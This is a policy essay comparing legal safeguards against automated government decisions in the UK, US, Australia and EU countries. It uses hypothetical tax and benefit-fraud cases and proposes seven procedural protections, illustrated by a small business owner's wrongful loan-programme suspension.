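The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They allow most fully automated decisions, provided that the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face stricter limits. These safeguards apply only when no human was meaningfully involved. The Department for Work and Pensions says that staff decide every case, so a benefit claimant would first have to show that the staff's involvement was not meaningful. The Data Protection Act 2018 also lets a government department withhold a person's risk classification if disclosing it would stop a system for combating tax evasion or benefit fraud from working effectively.

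American law provides the strongest safeguards for benefits, where *Goldberg* requires a hearing before welfare stops and the Privacy Act requires agencies to verify a match. For enforcement more generally, the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) advises agencies to say in their notices when an algorithmic tool provided "a meaningful basis" for an action, list such tools on their websites, train the staff who rely on them, and give people an effective way to complain. The advice covers tools built on written rules as well as learned models, but it excludes basic computing tools, which might include a simple match.

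The recommendation relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 and on White House guidance that a new memorandum replaced that April. The memorandum still calls for agencies to offer human review and a chance to appeal when high-impact AI harms someone, so the advice has official support, though less than before. Karanicolas, whose report informed the recommendation, warns that risk assessments are better at reducing structural harms than harms to individuals.

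Australia has changed its appeals system, through the new Administrative Review Tribunal, more than it has changed how government makes decisions. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with plain explanations and independent scrutiny of the rules that computers apply. The government consulted on such a framework from late 2024, but no general statute appears to be in force. From 10 December 2026, organisations must state in their privacy policies what personal information their computer programs use to make, or help make, significant decisions. Deanna Amato could not have learned from such a general policy why she lost her tax refund.

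### One case in eleven legal systems

These rules may differ less in their results than in their wording. To find out, an Italian-led project asked legal scholars how their own courts would decide the same hypothetical cases, and the *Italian Journal of Public Law* published the answers in 2026. The answers cover seven EU countries, the EU, the UK, the United States and China.

In *Case 5* (Zußner, Wang and others, 2026), a tax office sends Mrs Lupin a demand for extra tax and a penalty for fraud. Her income and tax are the same as the year before, and the office can say only that an algorithm produced the demand. She would win in nearly every country considered. The Dutch, Spanish, British and Italian scholars expected the demand to fail because it gave no reasons. In Germany it would fail for lack of evidence, because an algorithm's flag alone does not justify a tax bill. A German criminal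 court would also give the algorithm's output no weight as proof of fraud.

Court remedies differ by country. German and French tax courts can set the correct tax themselves, and the Austrian court must do so. In Britain the court would cancel the demand and leave the tax office to decide again, and in the Netherlands it could order a new decision or let the office repair its reasoning during the case. The remedy may matter more to a small target than the legal ground, because a court that sets the amount spares her a second dispute with the same office. The American contributors thought a court was unlikely to review the bill afresh, which seems too pessimistic because the Tax Court does decide disputes over additional tax afresh.

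Mr Capone, in *Case 6* (Zußner and others, 2026), is much worse off. An algorithm flags him for fraud, and the agency asks him to prove that he was unemployed while he received unemployment benefit, which he can't do. Most of the people the algorithm flags are foreigners, and outsiders cannot learn how it works. In Germany he would have to repay the money, because a claimant must prove the facts that entitle him to a benefit. Evidence that the algorithm unfairly selected foreigners would not help him avoid repayment, because German administrative law does not exclude evidence found through an unlawful search. The fraud charge would fail, however, because the prosecution must prove guilt.

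Dutch law makes discrimination easier to challenge, because if the figures raise a suspicion of bias, the agency must show that its system does not discriminate. In China, the burden of proof would also lie with the government. But Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, reports no case in which a Chinese citizen has obtained information in court about a public authority's algorithm. The British contributor thought the warning and the chance to send evidence would arguably be fair enough.

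The scholars also disagreed about whether Capone's system is high-risk under the AI Act. Parona, writing on EU law, concluded that it is not, because the Act exempts AI that detects financial fraud and some preparatory tools. The Dutch contributors thought it could be. Their reading fits the text better, because the exemption for financial fraud belongs to the entry on credit scoring, the entry on public benefits has no such exemption, and the exemption for preparatory tools does not apply to systems that profile individuals. If Parona were right, many flagged claimants would have no right to an explanation under Article 86 even after December 2027.

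Access to the algorithm also depends on whether the case concerns fraud. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in September 2025 that Civio, a non-profit organisation, could see the source code of a fixed-rule program that decides who qualifies for an energy subsidy. French law has recognised the source code of public algorithms as an administrative document since 2016, but an exception for investigating offences would keep it from both Lupin and Capone. De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, found that in several countries people in Capone's position could obtain only statistics, such as the nationalities of those flagged.

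The same comparison found that an association of unemployed people could probably take part in Capone's case in Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and the United States, but would have no standing to do so in France, Germany, Britain, Estonia or China. This matters because an association can see a pattern across its members' cases that Capone can't see in his own file.

Austria has a useful rule for stopped payments. If an algorithm blocks a payment to which someone is legally entitled, the block counts as a formal rejection, which the person can appeal (Zußner, 2026, *Case 1*). In Britain, a Universal Credit claimant cannot appeal against a suspended payment.

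These answers are all predictions about hypothetical facts, made by one or two scholars for each country. They are good evidence of what the law would allow, but they don't show how long Lupin would wait or whether she could find a lawyer.

### What to add

Most of these legal systems require agencies to give reasons. Their rules on evidence and timing are much weaker, and their rules on what the agency owes others affected by the same problem are the weakest. The seven safeguards proposed in the table would fill those gaps and apply to every automated finding, whether from a data match, a fixed rule or a learned model.

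| Proposed safeguard | Closest existing rule | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Notice names the finding and its inputs | American advice; EU right if no human really decides | A duty in every case |
| Case record sent unasked | EU right to see one's file | No need to ask |
| No sanction before a chance to reply | *Goldberg*; US benefit matches | Loans, contracts and refunds too |
| Agency corroborates the flag | US check on benefit matches | All findings, with no waiver |
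| Free neutral expert | Technical checks that Italian courts can order | Help before any lawsuit |
| Similar cases reopened | Australian duty to report systemic problems | Agency must search and repay |
| Reversal rates by size of target | US counts of suspensions by agency | Figures for small and large targets |

### A notice that names the finding

A notice should say that a computer produced the finding, what kind of system it was, and which facts about the person it used. "Maya" never learned why the British benefits department doubted her, whereas the Child Benefit parents knew which journey was in question and could answer. For a data match, one sentence would be enough, such as "Tax records show no wages paid under your business number in 2019." For a learned model, the agency could list the few facts that raised the score most. The agency would have to change its letter templates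 once. It would also have to store each finding with its inputs, but it needs to do that anyway to check its own work.

A gang that makes 500 false claims and receives 100 such letters could work out what a learned model looks for. An agency should therefore be able to keep an input secret if it can persuade an independent reviewer that disclosure would do serious harm. The agency should then have to prove its case without that input, though it could still use the input to decide whom to investigate.

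### The case record, unasked

ATI needed lawyers to reveal that the SBA's record of the company's suspension was almost empty. If the agency had to send the record with the notice, an official would have to assemble it before acting and might notice the gaps then.

The hypothetical agency that decided 100,000 cases a year with a learned model stopped payments in 6% of them. At 20 minutes each, preparing those 6,000 files would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one person's working year. Contractors' files are far larger, so agencies could send the index and main documents first.

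If officials send everything, the most important information might be hard to find. Ferrari Zumbini makes this point about training documentation, which can be too long for anybody to examine. The record should therefore contain only what is relevant to the decision about the person, with a one-page summary at the front. Officials would have to remove other people's data and the names of informants, and list each removal so that a reviewer could check whether it was justified.

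### A chance to reply before the sanction

The chance of a later hearing did not save the Eldridges' house. The agency should therefore normally wait 30 days after the notice reaches the target before acting. If it can't reach the target, it should try a second channel, such as the telephone. Unlike in Michigan, silence would not count as an admission, but the agency could then decide on the evidence it had.

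The best argument against making an agency wait before it imposes a sanction is that it may never recover what it pays to fraudsters in the meantime. For organised identity fraud, this argument is decisive. The agency should therefore be able to act at once if an official states in writing what would go wrong within the next 30 days, what evidence shows this, and why a milder measure would not be enough. Someone independent would then hold a hearing within ten days, which a gang using stolen identities is unlikely to attend, and the sanction would end automatically if the agency missed that deadline.

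Officials could come to treat every case as urgent, but German law offers a model for preventing this. In another of the Italian journal's invented cases, a man receives an immediate stadium ban after a computer marks him as a likely hooligan. According to De Bellis, a German court would cancel the ban unless objective facts pointed to an imminent or continuing threat. Agencies should have to meet the same test and publish how often they use the exception for urgent cases and how often the hearing ends the sanction.

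### Corroboration by the institution

Centrelink could have obtained Robodebt recipients' payslips from their employers. An agency with such powers should have to use them first, and should also have to find evidence that does not derive from the flag. Another agency's decision based on the same flag would not count, which would rule out the SBA's attempt to support one suspension of ATI with another.

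Spending an hour on each of the 65,000 invented flags would occupy about 36 people for a year. That is expensive, but reviewers would also find the fraud in that hour, and their work would make early action easier to defend.

Some facts are known only to the target. The tax office can't easily find out where a child slept, for example, and people could easily make false claims if they had to prove nothing. The burden of proof could therefore depend on the stage of the case. Someone asking for money would still have to show that she qualifies, while an agency seeking repayment or a penalty would have to prove its case. This goes further than German law, which would make Capone repay. Some people would keep overpayments because records had been lost, but the agency could limit that loss by checking claims when people make them. Nobody would need to keep payslips for ten years in case of an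 automated check.

### A free neutral expert

Few small targets can pay for an expert, and the American rules on recovering costs seldom help them. Tribunals should therefore employ a few experts who can examine any system that leads to sanctions. For each system, an expert would write one public report and then answer questions about individual cases, including by running altered versions of a person's record through it. If a tenth of the hypothetical agency's 6,000 targets each asked a question that took three hours to answer, one full-time expert could answer them all. At $200,000 a year, that would be about $33 for each person sanctioned.

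In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court required Idaho to provide access to the tool and to ensure that every participant had a suitable representative to help with a challenge. A representative can notice that a budget looks wrong, but usually needs an expert to find out why.

An expert paid by the state may come to share the state's view, and a mistake in the expert's report could cause hundreds of people to lose their cases. The tribunal should hire the expert with money the agency can't withdraw, and anyone who can afford a rival expert should be free to bring one. The expert should also check a random sample of cases in which nobody asked a question, since the most confident people will ask most often. People whose dispute turns on a missing document would still need help from a tax clinic or an advice charity.

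### Reopening similar cases

When people won Robodebt cases at the tribunal, their wins did not help anyone else. Once an agency loses or concedes a case because of a fault in its system, it should have to find every other case with the same fault, restore what it took and tell the people affected. Concessions must be included because an agency could otherwise settle individual cases to avoid wider consequences, as Centrelink tried to do with Madeleine Masterton.

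Searching for affected cases early is usually cheaper than doing it late. The Dutch childcare operation is so expensive partly because the government let the harm accumulate for years. Agencies would need to record which version of a rule or model produced each finding, or they couldn't tell which cases to reopen. Caputo reasonably worries that mass reversals could overwhelm an agency. The agency could correct cases by computer if its own data showed the right answer, and invite the remaining people to reply, starting with those who had lost most.

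The duty would give an agency a strong reason to fight a case it might have conceded, because conceding could mean reopening 10,000 others. The claimant might then wait years for money she would otherwise have received in a week. If the agency can't defend its decision in her case, it should pay her at once, whatever it goes on to argue about the system. Even so, some claimants would be worse off for the benefit of many others.

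### Reversal rates by size of target

American statistics do not compare small and large contractors, but agencies could do so with little extra work. They already know whom they sanctioned, who objected and who won, so they would only have to record each contractor's size. For individuals, they could record income and whether the person had a representative.

An invented example shows which numbers to publish:

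| | Small targets | Large targets |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 10,000 | 100 |
| Contested | 100 | 80 |
| Reversed | 50 | 40 |
| Share of contested cases reversed | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all sanctions reversed | 0.5% | 40% |

An agency should publish the results of random checks or benchmarking alongside both the share of contested cases reversed and the share of all sanctions reversed, because neither share shows how many sanctions were mistaken. If it published the first share alone, it would appear to treat everyone alike. If it published the second alone, it would appear to make hardly any mistakes with small targets, because they contest at a rate of 1%, compared with 80% for large targets.

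Publishing reversal figures could tempt agencies to concede weak cases early to improve their numbers. This would help the people whose cases were conceded, and would do little harm if concessions counted as reversals. A more serious danger is pressure on tribunals to keep reversals down, so the tribunals, rather than the agencies, should publish the figures.

### One suspension, day by day

Suppose Dana runs a hair salon and borrowed 20,000 dollars from the pandemic loan programme in 2020. Her application said she had four employees. In 2026 a data match that uses no AI finds no wages under her tax number. She did pay wages, but through a payroll company that reported them under its own number. She has since moved, and on day 40 she applies for a new 50,000-dollar SBA-backed loan.

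Under the current rules for loans and grants, an agency can treat an undeliverable notice as received five days after sending it. The table assumes the official takes all the time allowed.

| Day | Present rules | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SBA suspends her and lists her publicly | SBA marks her file, so that no new loan goes out unchecked |
| 3 | Notice goes to her old address and comes back | Official asks her 2020 lender for the payroll papers |
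| 8 | Notice counts as received | Lender is still searching |
| 20 | | Notice and record go out; the letter comes back |
| 24 | | Staff reach her by telephone and email the record |
| 30 | | She sends the payroll company's report |
| 34 | | Official closes the case and removes the mark |
| 38 | Her time to reply ends | |
| 50 | Bank finds her on the exclusion list and refuses the loan | Bank approves the loan |
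| 83 | Official confirms the suspension because nobody replied | |
| 113 | Last day to ask for a review | |
| 365 | Suspension lapses, unless the SBA seeks debarment | |

Under the present rules, Dana first hears of the suspension on day 50, twelve days after her deadline to reply. She can ask the official to accept a late answer, but he or she may refuse. If the letter, sent to an address from 2020, had reached her on day 5, she could have replied within a week and perhaps cleared her name before she applied for the loan.

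The mark on Dana's file is a mild interim measure, and it would have delayed her new loan if she had applied in the first month. She does not need the expert, because a single document settles the matter. If the lender had found its papers by day 10, the case would have ended without her knowing. After day 34, the SBA would have to look for other borrowers who used payroll companies, since the same match would have flagged them too. It would also have to count Dana's case as a withdrawn flag against a small target.

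If she had invented the four employees, the proposal would help her a little by keeping her off the exclusion list for perhaps two months longer. The mark would keep her from getting a new SBA loan during that time, but another agency that relied on the list might still lend to her.

The larger difficulty is staff time. If each case took an official four hours, corroborating all 870,000 suspensions would occupy more than 1,900 people for a year, which the SBA could not provide. But most of these borrowers want nothing further from the SBA, so it could mark their files, write to them, and first investigate those who replied or applied for new money. If 1% applied in a year, those 8,700 applications would occupy about 20 people.
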